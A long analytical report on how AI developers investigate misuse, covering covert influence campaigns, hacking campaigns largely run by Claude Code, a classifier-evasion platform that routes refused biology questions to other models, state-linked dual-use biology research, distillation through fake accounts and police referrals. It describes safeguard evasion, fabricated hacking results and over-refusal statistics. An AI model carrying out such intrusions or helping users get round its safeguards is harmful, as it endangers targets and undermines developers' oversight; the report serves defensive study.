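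A campaign can get round this problem by reaching an audience that somebody else has built. On 8 October 2026, OpenAI reported on a Russian campaign in Latin America that ran a fake research centre with real local employees, who apparently did not know whom they were working for. It was the first operation OpenAI had placed in Category Five, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*. Antoniuk (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the employees had written much of what the centre published. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports for their superiors.

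One of those reports described how operatives posed as a regional education authority in Peru and persuaded schools to hold events about Ukraine. The events featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet confirmed that one event took place. After Polish news covered it, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning Bandera's admirers from entering Poland, according to KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). OpenAI also found that planting stories in established news outlets reached more people than running fake social media accounts.

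The operators' reports needed checking because some were false. According to CNA, the operators had asked ChatGPT to find incidents in the target countries that they could take credit for. An investigator who believed the reports would have overestimated the campaign's effect, as the operators wanted their superiors to.

The scale measures how far a message travels, not whether it persuades anyone. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* also objects that the scale suits operations meant to go viral but works badly for others. An operator who spends months making friends in an online group under a fake identity may have an effect without reaching a large audience. Harassment is another example. The Chinese user's reports included a fake obituary for a living dissident and claimed that some targets had posted less or given up. If those claims are true, the operation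 worked on some of the people it was meant to silence, even if hardly anyone else saw it.

### The September 2025 espionage campaign

In a hacking operation, unlike an influence operation, the model may carry out part of the attack itself. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group, labelled GTG-1002, that tried to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic detected the activity in mid-September 2025 and spent ten days working out its extent. The company confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

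The group used Claude Code, a version of Claude that can run commands as well as write them. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, and Anthropic estimated that Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the "tactical" work. Anthropic considered this the first documented case of a large-scale cyber attack with so little human involvement. In the announcement that accompanied the report, it attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group with "high confidence".

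The estimate of 80 to 90% is an inference from Claude's records. At its busiest, the group sent several requests a second, which is too fast for people typing instructions. The attackers also fed in far more data than Claude wrote back, which Anthropic took as a sign that Claude was sorting stolen files rather than explaining things to a human reader. The request rate is good evidence of automation, but the ratio of input to output is weaker evidence because anyone who pastes in a long document and asks for a summary produces the same pattern.

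Anthropic does not say what the percentage measures. In one of its examples, the model worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. In another, the model worked for two to six hours and a person for five to 20 minutes. People therefore did between about 1% and 14% of the work in these examples, measured by time. But they made all the important decisions, of which Anthropic counted perhaps four to six per campaign. Anthropic could also see only what passed through Claude. If the attackers spent weeks building their system or discussing targets elsewhere, the true human share was larger.

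The model's hacking was also unreliable. Its output included passwords it had supposedly obtained, which did not work, and public information labeled as a discovery, so the attackers had to check its results.

Security specialists criticised the report within days. In *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, Murray (2025) objected that the report contained no *indicators of compromise*, the digital traces that let other organisations check whether the same attackers have entered their systems. Murray also thought the low success rate might reflect the model's tendency to make things up. Critics quoted by The Stack complained that Anthropic had named no tools and had not matched the attackers' methods to the standard list. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of frightening people so that governments would regulate open models out of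 existence. The security researcher Daniel Card called the report a "marketing stunt", according to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*.

The objection about missing evidence is stronger than the one about motives. Anthropic benefits when people believe its models are powerful and carefully monitored, but that does not make the report false. However, the report gave no indicators or named victims, so nobody outside Anthropic could test the attribution or the 80 to 90% figure. SC Media took a reasonable middle position, saying that statements from victims, governments and independent researchers would increase confidence, but that their absence did not invalidate the claims.

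Anthropic also corrected its announcement the next day. The original version gave the attack's speed as thousands of requests per second, and the corrected one says "thousands of requests, often multiple per second". That is still faster than any human team could work, but the first figure was too high by a factor of several hundred or more, and speed was the main evidence for the attack's autonomy.

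### A Russian case with outside evidence

Anthropic's September 2026 report answered some of this criticism by including indicators of compromise for several cases. One case is GTG-20006, a hacking operation against governments, embassies, think tanks and defence companies, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Anthropic identified more than 20 target organisations. The attackers copied whole mailboxes from at least two makers of drone components and stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a government authority in North Africa. They also set up AI agents to check whether security products had detected their malware and, if so, to rework it.

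Anthropic attributed the operation cautiously, describing its methods and targets as consistent with Russian state espionage. It said this attribution was consistent with public reports linking the actor to a group called Midnight Blizzard, which the American and British governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR.

Microsoft (2026) had investigated part of the same operation from the victims' side. In July, it described attacks on travellers through hotel Wi-Fi networks and attributed them to a sub-group of Midnight Blizzard because the techniques and victims resembled those of earlier attacks. It observed that AI supported a significant part of the operation. Microsoft did not yet know how the attackers got into the hotel networks but suspected that they had reached services shared by many venues. Anthropic later reported that the attackers had compromised at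 least three companies that run Wi-Fi for hotels, which fits that suspicion.

This is much better evidence than Anthropic offered for GTG-1002, although the investigations were not fully independent, since Microsoft thanked Anthropic and OpenAI for their help. The conclusion that the SVR used Claude also depends on three judgements: that the Claude users are the people Microsoft tracked, that those people belong to Midnight Blizzard, and that Midnight Blizzard belongs to the SVR. If each judgement were independent and 90% certain, the three together would be only about 73% certain (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), so careful wording such as "consistent with" is warranted.

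### What 832 banned accounts were doing

One can learn little about ordinary offenders from a famous case. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They chose accounts with enough detail about the user's methods, so the sample was not random and included only part of all such bans in that year.

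They summarized each account's activity and matched the methods to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of how attackers work. The catalogue lists "tactics", which are aims such as avoiding detection or stealing data, and "techniques", which are ways of achieving them. The accounts yielded 13,873 observations, covering all 14 tactics and 482 techniques. A typical account used 16 techniques.

Most of the users wanted help with preparation. They used Claude to develop tools (69%), nearly always malicious software, and to disguise files or code (65%). Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, used it to move between computers inside a victim's network.

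Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The score combines the threat the user poses, the model's contribution to the harm the user asked for, and the actual or possible impact. They add these parts, whereas traditional risk formulas multiply them. Suppose each part runs from 0 to 10, and somebody with clear intent builds working malware with the model's help but has no known victim. Scores of 9, 9 and 0 would multiply to 0 but add up to 18 out of 30. Adding keeps such a person visible to investigators before any attack, but it also means the score cannot predict whether an attack will succeed.

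The share of accounts at medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second. Accounts used to move through victims' networks scored 56.4 on average, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample. The user's technical skill correlated only weakly with the rest of the score (0.28), as did the number of techniques (0.27). An investigator who assumes that only experts can run dangerous operations will therefore overlook some of the worst cases.

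The link between moving through a network and a high score is partly a result of the scoring itself, because Guru and colleagues give that activity one of the heaviest weights. They also concede that better detection may explain part of the rise in risk. The way they chose accounts could matter too, because somebody who breaks into a live network leaves more for an investigator to describe than somebody who asks for a piece of code. A shift in what investigators recorded would therefore change the sample. The study supports the claim that the accounts Anthropic caught and documented became more dangerous, but it gives much weaker support to Guru and colleagues' broader claim that the number of attackers using AI is growing.

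The study also disclosed more about GTG-1002, which received the maximum score of 100. The group used 30 techniques across 13 tactics, but dozens of medium-risk accounts each used about as many. GTG-1002 differed because the model chained the steps together and decided what to do next, and the standard catalogue has no entry for this. The study answered the complaint that nobody had matched the group's methods to the catalogue, but it did not include the digital traces that defenders had asked for.

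### Uplift in real operations

Anthropic assesses uplift in these cases by speed, scale and depth. It does not define these terms precisely, but cases in its September 2026 report suggest what they mean. For speed, one criminal went from a single stolen credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. For scale, a lone French-speaking activist went after 42 political organisations, media outlets and related targets, and got into at least 14. Depth seems to cover how demanding the work is and how far it reaches into a target. For example, the same activist exploited a previously undocumented flaw in website software and built a search engine for tens of millions of stolen personal records.

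These cases have no control group, unlike Zhang and colleagues' experiment with novices. Anthropic says that such campaigns would have needed many skilled people a year earlier, which is plausible but is an expert's estimate. Comparing what the same actor did before and after adopting AI would be a fairer test, but a lab can rarely do this because it has no records of what attackers did before they used its model.

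In October 2025, OpenAI reported that the actors it had banned were mostly adding AI to their existing ways of working. It found no evidence of new tactics or of capabilities they could not have got from other sources. Its models had refused openly malicious requests, so users asked for innocent-looking pieces of code and probably assembled them elsewhere. By contrast, Anthropic announced a month later that a model had run most of an espionage campaign.

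The two labs were partly answering different questions. OpenAI asked whether its models had given attackers anything *new*, while Anthropic asked how much faster and more widely attackers could work. An attacker who uses only familiar methods against 30 targets at once has gained a great deal, but only by Anthropic's measure. Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that none of its cases depended on an entirely novel technique, and that AI had changed the economics of the attacks. The first claim seems slightly inconsistent with the undocumented flaw, unless a new flaw does not count as a new technique.

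How attackers used the models explains more of the difference than when they used them. Models improved quickly between OpenAI's report and the cases Anthropic published a year later, but GTG-1002 was active in September 2025, before OpenAI's report came out. In the case of the Russian-speaking malware developers, OpenAI stated that nobody had used its models to *run* the tools, whereas GTG-1002 had Claude Code run its tools. Agentic tools alone don't explain the difference, however, because 80% of the accounts in Guru and colleagues' sample used Claude Code, and most of their users still wanted help with preparation.

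How the cases were chosen probably explains much of the contrast. Anthropic warns that its September cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel ones it had found. In the broader sample of 832 accounts, users were typically building and disguising malicious software, which is close to what OpenAI described. Most attackers probably used AI to speed up their own work, while a small but apparently growing number let it carry out the attacks. All but one of the September cases involved Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, so they do not show what attackers could do with its most capable systems. The exception concerned covert copying of a model.

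These reports cannot show how common such attacks are. OpenAI counted more than 40 networks it disrupted and reported between February 2024 and October 2025, but not how many it looked for or missed. Guru and colleagues do not give the total number of accounts Anthropic banned for cyber activity. Without those figures, a longer report could reflect more crime, more investigators at the lab or a decision to publish more.

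The cases a lab finds probably also over-represent careless people. Iranian propagandists hid their location from Anthropic's systems but repeatedly named their institutions and jobs in conversation with Claude. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told KJZZ that the Russian operatives in Latin America had used AI to save work, and "it helped get them caught". OpenAI would have found much less evidence on an operative who wrote status reports by hand.

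Each lab sees only the part of an operation that passes through its own models. Anthropic usually can't follow an influence campaign after its material is published, and the campaign against Takaichi continued after ChatGPT refused to plan it. Many actors use several companies' models. OpenAI learned that an influence operation Anthropic had exposed in 2025 was run by an actor OpenAI had disrupted the year before. It could make the connection only because Anthropic had published the details.

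### Judging how much the model did

Much of this would be familiar to an investigator at a social media company or a security firm, including the shared servers, the copied articles and the search for a client. Estimating the model's share of the work is newer and requires knowing how AI agents behave. One instruction from a person may set off hundreds of requests, some of them from copies of the model started by a lead agent. An investigator who assumed that a person had typed each request might mistake a single operator for a large team.

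The degree of autonomy can also vary within one operation. In GTG-20006, people chose each target, the model ran commands on the victims' systems, and some scheduled jobs collected stolen files without human involvement. Anthropic also warns against treating autonomy as a measure of harm, because people directed every step of several of its most serious cases. Investigators have to assess the two separately, which is difficult with MITRE's catalogue of techniques because it has no entry for orchestration or autonomous decisions. Guru and colleagues have begun discussing possible additions with MITRE.

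Investigators also benefit from knowing how models fail. Claude kept detailed records of the GTG-1002 campaign, including lists of stolen passwords and important finds, and some entries were false. An investigator used to hackers' notes might take such a list as proof of a break-in and warn a company that had lost nothing. Someone who has tested models would expect invented results and check the list against what the victims' computers sent back. Alignment researchers have this experience, but Anthropic credits the GTG-1002 investigation to Threat Intelligence, a team within Safeguards, and does not mention alignment researchers.

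Threat Intelligence also used Claude extensively to analyse the enormous amount of data from the GTG-1002 case, so its staff had to guard against the same errors the attackers had run into. Anthropic did not publish an error rate for that analysis.

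## Judging research that could aid biological weapons

Someone investigating a hacking operation usually knows early on that something is wrong and has to find out who is behind it. In biology, an investigator may know the laboratory, the funder and the project title and still not know whether anyone is doing anything wrong, because the users are often working scientists whose research a public health agency might well fund.

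This research is hard to judge largely because someone developing a medicine and someone making a weapon can ask the same question, word for word. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) adds the example of captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed after isolating the parts of a snake venom that make human blood pressure crash.

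Asking about intent does not always help, because the user may not know what the research is for. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic cites Biopreparat, a Soviet weapons programme with thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive science. An investigator who correctly judged one of them sincere would have learned almost nothing about the programme.

The report describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic knows of no company that had previously published such evidence from its own platform. It withholds the names of the institutions and countries, and it does not allege that any of the scientists intended harm. The chikungunya case is the only one for which it explains what first drew its attention.

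| Research | What the classifier did | Models | Help from Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya virus | Blocked the grant application | Not named | Later editing of research texts |
| Bird flu | Kept the work off stronger models, by Anthropic's account | Sonnet 4, Haiku 4.5 | Planning, data analysis, editing |
| Orthopoxviruses | Let the work through | Opus 5 | A complete grant application |
| Animal venoms | Let most of the work through | Not named | An atlas of toxins and software to optimise them |
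| Toxin redesign | Let most of the work through | Not named | Computer redesign and progress reports |

### Chikungunya and bird flu

The grant application that Anthropic's classifier blocked in May 2026 concerned chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that can cause severe pain for weeks and has no licensed treatment. The applicants wanted to do *gain-of-function* research, which means changing an organism's genes to give it a new or stronger property, in this case the ability to spread and to evade immunity. Such research can help develop vaccines, but it can also produce a more dangerous virus.

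The case needed a biologist to assess what the experiments might produce and an investigator to examine everything else. The application referred to civilian researchers, although the work would be done at a military institute. Many users of the covert platform behind the application were virologists with ties to civilian or military institutions. The platform's developers knew that these users disliked refusals, so they built a way to send refused questions to another company's model. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, points out that Anthropic did not say which model that was or whether it answered.

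The operator returned within days of the bans. Claude then wrote much of the code that steered biology questions towards more permissive models. The developer had described this to Claude as a way to reduce excessive refusals. A biology classifier is unlikely to catch such a request because it looks like ordinary software work.

Claude also helped edit texts about the continuing chikungunya research. The texts described the changes to the virus as a loss of function rather than a gain, and only a virologist could judge whether that was fair. Anthropic infers from the texts that the project had gone beyond a funding proposal. It also cites the case as evidence that its classifiers protect this area robustly. That is true of the application but harder to accept for the editing.

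In the same month, Anthropic found a researcher outside the United States who was planning experiments on how highly pathogenic bird flu adapts to mammals and causes disease beyond the airways. These viruses have killed about half the people with confirmed infections but do not yet spread efficiently from person to person. The project was at an early stage. The researcher worked in what Anthropic calls a credible institutional context, and labels on some genetic data suggested the group had the virus in its laboratory.

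The researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, all with two of Anthropic's weakest models. Anthropic says the researcher had no other choice because of the classifiers on its stronger models. That is plausible, but the report mentions no blocked attempt on a stronger model, which would have been direct evidence.

Anthropic rates the help as "primarily clerical", an odd description of work that included designing the study and deciding which experiments to do first. Anthropic based the rating partly on its knowledge that Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 cannot do biology at an expert's level, so it needed someone who had tested the models as well as someone who could follow the science.

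### Poxviruses, venoms and toxins

A user at a state-associated laboratory had Opus 5 write a grant application to study how orthopoxviruses, which include the viruses that cause smallpox and mpox, disable an immune defence. The user planned to handle live viruses under high containment. The model took about an hour and supplied everything from the central hypothesis to the statistics and the contingency plans. This is probably the most substantial help in the five cases.

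The classifier let the application through because it was explicitly about weakening the virus, by removing a gene and confirming that the altered virus did less harm to mice. But anyone who learns which genes matter for weakening a virus also learns which ones to preserve. Nothing in the application suggested a second purpose, and there may not have been one.

The account itself looked much worse. Somebody had opened it shortly beforehand with a randomly generated email address, and it shared connections with accounts Anthropic had already banned. It turned out to belong to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, who together exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. An investigator had to separate one customer's hour of messages from the rest before anyone could judge the science.

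In the venom case, a researcher used Claude to compile an atlas of toxins from several groups of venomous animals and to build software that optimised their properties. The stated goal was to develop new painkillers, antidepressants and other medicines. The atlas also covered molecules that cause paralysis, derived from toxins that the member countries of the Australia Group have agreed to put under export control. The researchers cited journal articles on the dual uses of protein design, so they knew about the problem. The user's statements to Claude showed that the state supported the work. International compliance assessments had already raised concerns about this class of toxins, and about AI, in that location.

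The last researcher, also working under a state programme, redesigned a range of toxins on a computer, mostly for medical purposes. The work covered part of a bacterial toxin and a protein from a virus that causes a haemorrhagic fever on the World Health Organization's list of priority diseases. Claude helped write the quarterly progress reports, and the researcher told it to keep the identity of the toxin and the viral proteins vague, so Anthropic could see information that readers of the reports could not.

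Anthropic says its classifier let most of the venom and toxin work through by design. The classifier was meant to stop novices from making known weapons with catastrophic potential, while this work was done by specialists on new molecules that do not spread from person to person. Anthropic does not separately estimate how much Claude helped with the venom work or the toxin work.

Outside scientists doubt that the help was decisive. Wain-Hobson's *Anthropic Park 2* quotes Marc Eloit, a virologist retired from the Institut Pasteur, who had seen nothing in the report that people could not have done without AI, although he thinks AI brings such methods within reach of more people. Anthropic does not claim that the help was decisive. It presents the cases as evidence that state-linked researchers want its models for sensitive work, and says they do not show that Claude is bringing a biological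 attack closer.

Anthropic's 30-day search of activity linked to state institutions gives context for the five cases. It found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary. Some had notable dual-use potential, but Anthropic does not say how many. The search had no comparison group, so it cannot show that these institutions do more dual-use research than others. A similar search of American universities and military laboratories would very likely find dual-use research too.

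### What secrecy says about intent

Andrew Weber, a former American assistant secretary of defence who reviewed the report before its release, called its five cases examples of "state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, was more careful, saying of the chikungunya research that nobody knew whether anyone meant to turn it into a weapon. Volz reports both views in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. Weber may have other grounds for his view, but the published evidence does not support it.

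Klein still found it concerning that a military institution was doing gain-of-function research. Gregory Koblentz, who studies biological defence at George Mason University, told Gounder that military research is not necessarily offensive, since the American military also studies infectious diseases that threaten its troops. He added that the pathogens in the report are current public health problems where they circulate, so studying them is not suspicious in itself.

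All five groups hid their locations. Koblentz accepts that secrecy can indicate a weapons programme, but says it can also mean that scientists want the best available tools for their careers. Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist and long-standing critic of risky virus research, is unsympathetic to that explanation. He argues that conscientious researchers do not conceal their identity, and that identification is part of how scientists come to trust each other.

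Koblentz has the stronger argument about location. Suppose one in 200 projects at institutions of this kind serves a weapons programme. Every scientist in a country where Anthropic offers no service has to get around the regional block to use Claude, whatever the project is for, so finding that a user has done so leaves the estimate at one in 200.

A better clue is something that weapons researchers do more often than others. Suppose that 60% of weapons projects and 5% of civilian ones hide what they are working on in their own progress reports. Among the projects that do this, the share serving a weapons programme would be

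(0.60 × 1) / (0.60 × 1 + 0.05 × 199) = 0.057

or about 6%. The numbers are invented, but they show why the vague progress reports deserve more attention than the disguised connections, and also why even a good clue can leave an innocent explanation far more likely. A civilian laboratory may want to protect a patent.

More biological expertise does not settle what an experiment is for. In *Anthropic Park*, Wain-Hobson could see no reason to do the chikungunya experiments today except to threaten or cause harm. According to his later survey of the reactions, the biologist Kristian Andersen told the journal *Science* that the work was just basic research. A biologist can say what an experiment might produce and how dangerous that would be. To judge its purpose, Koblentz would look at the researcher's publications, the institution's affiliations, the funding and any independent evidence of a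 state weapons programme. Investigators routinely check some of these, but evidence of a weapons programme is mostly held by governments.

Anthropic banned the accounts in the venom and toxin cases for breaking its rule on supported regions. That rule applies whatever the user's purpose, so Anthropic did not have to determine their purpose before acting. Reviewers can apply such a rule consistently, but it does not distinguish a weapons laboratory from a children's hospital in the same city, and a scientist doing the same work in a supported country would not have broken it. An expert in AI and biosecurity who spoke to Gounder anonymously thought the cases were consistent with legitimate researchers seeking the help that colleagues in America and Europe already have.

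### From known weapons to dual-use research

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with added protections that it later described as "narrowly focused" on certain weapons tasks. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, said at the time that the company was trying to block only the most pernicious misuses, according to TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*. The narrow focus made sense for a model that might help a beginner but had little to offer an expert. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4 and later Sonnet 4.5 were well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research.

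Anthropic judged that Claude Fable 5, one of its newest models, outperformed experts on some complex biological tasks and could give a malicious user significant uplift. It therefore released the model in June 2026 with almost all biology questions blocked and redirected to an older model. The launch drew an immediate backlash from AI researchers, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*. Anthropic had expected frustration, but it chose a very broad classifier because refining a narrower one would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months.

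On 7 August, Anthropic introduced the narrower classifier. Staff had rewritten its list of permitted and prohibited content, with advice from experts inside and outside the company, and retrained it on new examples. In Anthropic's tests, it redirected about 85% fewer biology questions. If the two classifiers faced similar traffic, Anthropic had decided to let Fable 5 answer about six of every seven questions it had been redirecting. Many of these came from people who wanted to understand a laboratory result or a symptom.

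The new classifier still blocks virology, toxicology and molecular design, which are the subjects of the five cases. It redirects those questions to Opus 5, the model that wrote the orthopoxvirus application in an hour. The wider limits therefore reduce, but don't eliminate, the help a specialist can get. Their value depends on how much weaker Opus 5 is at this work.

Few outsiders can check these judgments. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of a later model's chemical and biological risks, found that Anthropic relied largely on subjective evidence and had disclosed no third-party evaluation in this area. Better evidence is hard to get. Steph Guerra, who leads work on AI and biology at the think tank RAND, points out that nobody can run a test in which someone builds a biological weapon. Jasper Götting of SecureBio adds that even a partial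 answer usually takes slow and costly laboratory experiments. Both spoke to the Financial Times for The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence*. Model researchers can therefore tell policy writers that the risk has grown, but not by how much.

That uncertainty hinders scientists. The bioinformatics company LatchBio tested a later version of the model on several sets of biology problems and published the results in *When it answers, Fable 5.1 is strong*. On one set, the model refused 16.8% of the time in Anthropic's coding tool and 49.3% of the time in another. Both tools were given the same problems, so much of the difference had nothing to do with how dangerous the problems were.

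In *When AI safety blocks vaccine research*, a researcher who had run into AI safety limits asks whether a model could tell that a user means well. The orthopoxvirus case suggests it could not do this reliably, because the user's purpose can be unclear even when an application is entirely about weakening a virus.

Some biologists reject the reasoning behind the limits altogether. *Anthropic, please don't ruin bio for everyone*, an essay by an anonymous biologist, was published by Cremieux in June, before the five cases. It argues that a vivid story about misuse is no substitute for data, and that with Chinese models available, regulation would delay access to the most advanced capabilities by less than a year. The cases supply some of the missing data, since they show that people seek this help covertly, but they do not show that anyone was harmed. They also partly support the point about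 other models, because the chikungunya platform sent its refused questions elsewhere.

### Whether verified users are the answer

Anthropic concludes that a classifier cannot allow the benefits of such research while preventing the harm, and that Anthropic can safely offer its most advanced biological capabilities only to vetted users. The first conclusion is sound, but the venom and toxin cases do not prove it, because the classifier in those cases was not meant to block the work. Fable 5's classifier is meant to block it and appears to recognise toxicology well enough, but it can't recognise the purpose of a request. This limit follows from the nature of the requests, without any case studies.

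Suppose 10,000 scientists send the same question and one of them is working on a weapon. A classifier given only the question has to treat them alike, so it either refuses 9,999 legitimate scientists or helps the dangerous one. Now suppose a vetting process approves 95% of the legitimate scientists and has a 90% chance of stopping the dangerous one. About 500 people lose access unfairly, and the chance that the dangerous one gets help falls to 10%.

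The nine-in-ten figure is the weak point, because a state weapons programme may have the laboratory, publication record and official grant that a lone attacker would struggle to invent. Its scientists may also sincerely believe they are working on a vaccine, as many at Biopreparat did, so vetting them as individuals would achieve little. Anthropic would have to judge the institution or exclude whole countries. Its regional rule already excludes whole countries, and all five groups got round it.

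In 2025, Anthropic was already exempting some users from its biology classifiers after checking their organisation's legitimacy, their compliance with Anthropic's policies and their information security. More scientists now depend on such vetting. According to Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*, biologists and chemists were still limited to Opus models at the end of August 2026, and only the first participants had joined a programme, which Anthropic was building with the American government, to give access to stronger models. Vetted life scientists can now apply to use Claude Mythos 5.2.

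Anthropic also has its own interest in biology. It has built a laboratory for physical experiments in the San Francisco Bay Area and plans early-stage work on drugs for neglected diseases, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab as it ramps up AI*. A spokesperson said the laboratory was not specifically for drug discovery. Still, a company that does biology and also decides which outside biologists may use its best model has a conflict of interest that a social media company does not have when it decides whom to ban for spam.

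Google DeepMind has described a similar mix of methods but given less detail about cases. Dawn Bloxwich, whose team investigates suspicious activity on its models, told the Financial Times that the information needed for a biological weapon is also used to make an antidote or a vaccine. According to The AZB's *Google DeepMind*, the company combines classifiers that run during conversations with monitoring of users' behaviour and targeted searches of its logs. AI News' *Examining Google DeepMind AI bioresilience push* reports that the company also tries to work out which actors are most likely to attempt misuse and what currently stops them, and that it plans more work on threat intelligence.

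Google told the BBC, for an article that Wain-Hobson cites, that somebody had asked its Gemini model for a complete guide to making weaponised biological agents. A reviewer can judge that request without a biologist's help. By Anthropic's reasoning, the request also suggests an unsophisticated user, since a capable one would have asked for help with something that looked like medicine.

Restrictions on general-purpose models can address only part of the problem. A bioengineer argues in War on the Rocks that specialised biological design tools matter more than chatbots, and that people can build them with a fraction of a frontier lab's resources. The article also recommends legally required screening of synthetic DNA orders, because most other laboratory supplies have too many uses to indicate what a buyer is making. Google DeepMind also supports mandatory screening, but warns that AI could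 produce harmful sequences that current checks would miss.

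## Acting on a finding

Once investigators have established a case, the developer must decide how to respond. It can ban the accounts, or leave them open and keep watching. It can warn other companies, notify the authorities or publish what it found. It can also change its safeguards, or withdraw a capability from ordinary users and offer it only to people it has vetted, an arrangement called *trusted access*. Developers often take several of these steps at once. After the chikungunya investigation, Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the networks that hid the users' location, and gave its findings to governments and the other AI labs affected.

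### Bans and second accounts

A ban is quick, needs nobody else's cooperation and is easy to reverse. Under the procedure in OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), staff who confirm a serious violation aim to cut off the user's access immediately. They may also ban the user's other accounts and try to prevent new ones. The user can appeal.

The effect of a ban depends on how quickly the developer finds the person's next account. Suppose someone needs three days to regain access after each ban. If investigators take 30 days to find each new account, that person has access for 30 of every 33 days, or 91% of the time. If investigators take two days, the person has access 40% of the time.

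Attempts to copy Claude show the problem on a large scale. *Distillation* means training one model on the answers of a stronger one, and it is a normal way to make a cheaper model when the stronger model's owner agrees. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic accused seven Chinese developers of distilling Claude covertly, often through fake accounts. It published totals for five of them.

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Fake accounts |
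|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | Nearly 5,000 in the first of two pools |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | 5,380 in one network |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | Not given |
| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 273 in one ten-day run |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | More than 1,500 |

When Anthropic banned the first pool of accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second. At its peak, the campaign sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account. Some accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, which suggests that they came from a reseller with several clients, for which losing a few thousand accounts is an ordinary business expense.

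Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation so that it can act against all of them together. This is the main argument for watching longer, since an early ban may show the operator what gave the account away and leave the rest of the network running, but the offender keeps getting help in the meantime. After the operator in the chikungunya case came back, Anthropic learned more about the research, but Claude was also helping with it. Anthropic does not say whether it left the new accounts open on purpose. Waiting a few more weeks lets someone who is copying a model collect more training data, but it is hard to justify when the user may be close to a weapon, unless the classifiers are reliably blocking the dangerous answers.

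Anthropic can also require an account's owner to verify their identity if there are signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail. This makes fake accounts more expensive but does less to prevent the use of stolen ones. Some of the copying went through access keys stolen from real companies, and those companies would pass an identity check.

This work also protects Anthropic's business. Anthropic says copying lets a rival acquire capabilities in a fraction of the time and at a fraction of the cost. It also says copying is a safety risk because a copied model does not inherit the original's safeguards. Its own research found that distillation can pass on dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects, though the report gives no figures for that research. The safety argument is plausible, but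 Anthropic would have had good reason to fight copying without it, and the same Threat Intelligence team investigates both copying and weapons.

The investigation also involved people who had never chosen to use Claude. Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude, so Anthropic received those customers' conversations and described several in its report.

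### When to tell the police

Banning a user doesn't protect the people that user may be planning to hurt. In February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, allegedly killed two family members at home and six people at a school, five of them children, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026). OpenAI had banned the suspect's ChatGPT account eight months earlier. The attack was far smaller than the harms OpenAI's framework calls severe, but the case has produced the most detailed public record of how a lab decides whether to call the police.

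In a letter to Canada's AI minister, OpenAI's vice president of global policy gave the company's version of events (O'Leary, 2026). An automated system flagged the attacker's account in June 2025, and reviewers considered whether to refer it to the police. They did not find "credible and imminent planning", which was OpenAI's threshold for a referral. OpenAI had a system for spotting banned users who return, but it found the attacker's second account only after the attacker's name became public.

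The plaintiffs in the lawsuits that followed claim instead that a safety team recommended a referral and that OpenAI's leaders overruled it. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, denied that the executive blamed in the suits was involved in the decision, and rejected the suggestion that those responsible did not prioritise safety. Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation, also reports that employees wanted to alert the police and that leaders decided against it.

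British Columbia has also sued, arguing that one phone call could have prevented the attack. Outsiders cannot judge this because OpenAI has refused to show the province the conversations, according to Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI*. Even after a call, the police would have had to prevent an attack that was eight months away.

According to Mint, OpenAI staff from investigations, operations, product policy and legal met in the summer of 2025 to work out criteria for police referrals, using about ten cases. Investigators wanted to refer far more than the 15 to 30 cases a year that the company was then sending, while legal staff put more weight on privacy. The company was also concerned about the distress to a young person and their family when officers arrive unannounced. Mint does not mention alignment researchers.

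OpenAI employees debated one case in which a teenager in Texas spent hours having ChatGPT role-play a shooting at his school. He uploaded a map of the building and pictures of himself with a gun. OpenAI did not refer him, and as far as its employees know, he has not hurt anyone. Such a conversation is alarming, but a reviewer cannot tell from it whether the user will act.

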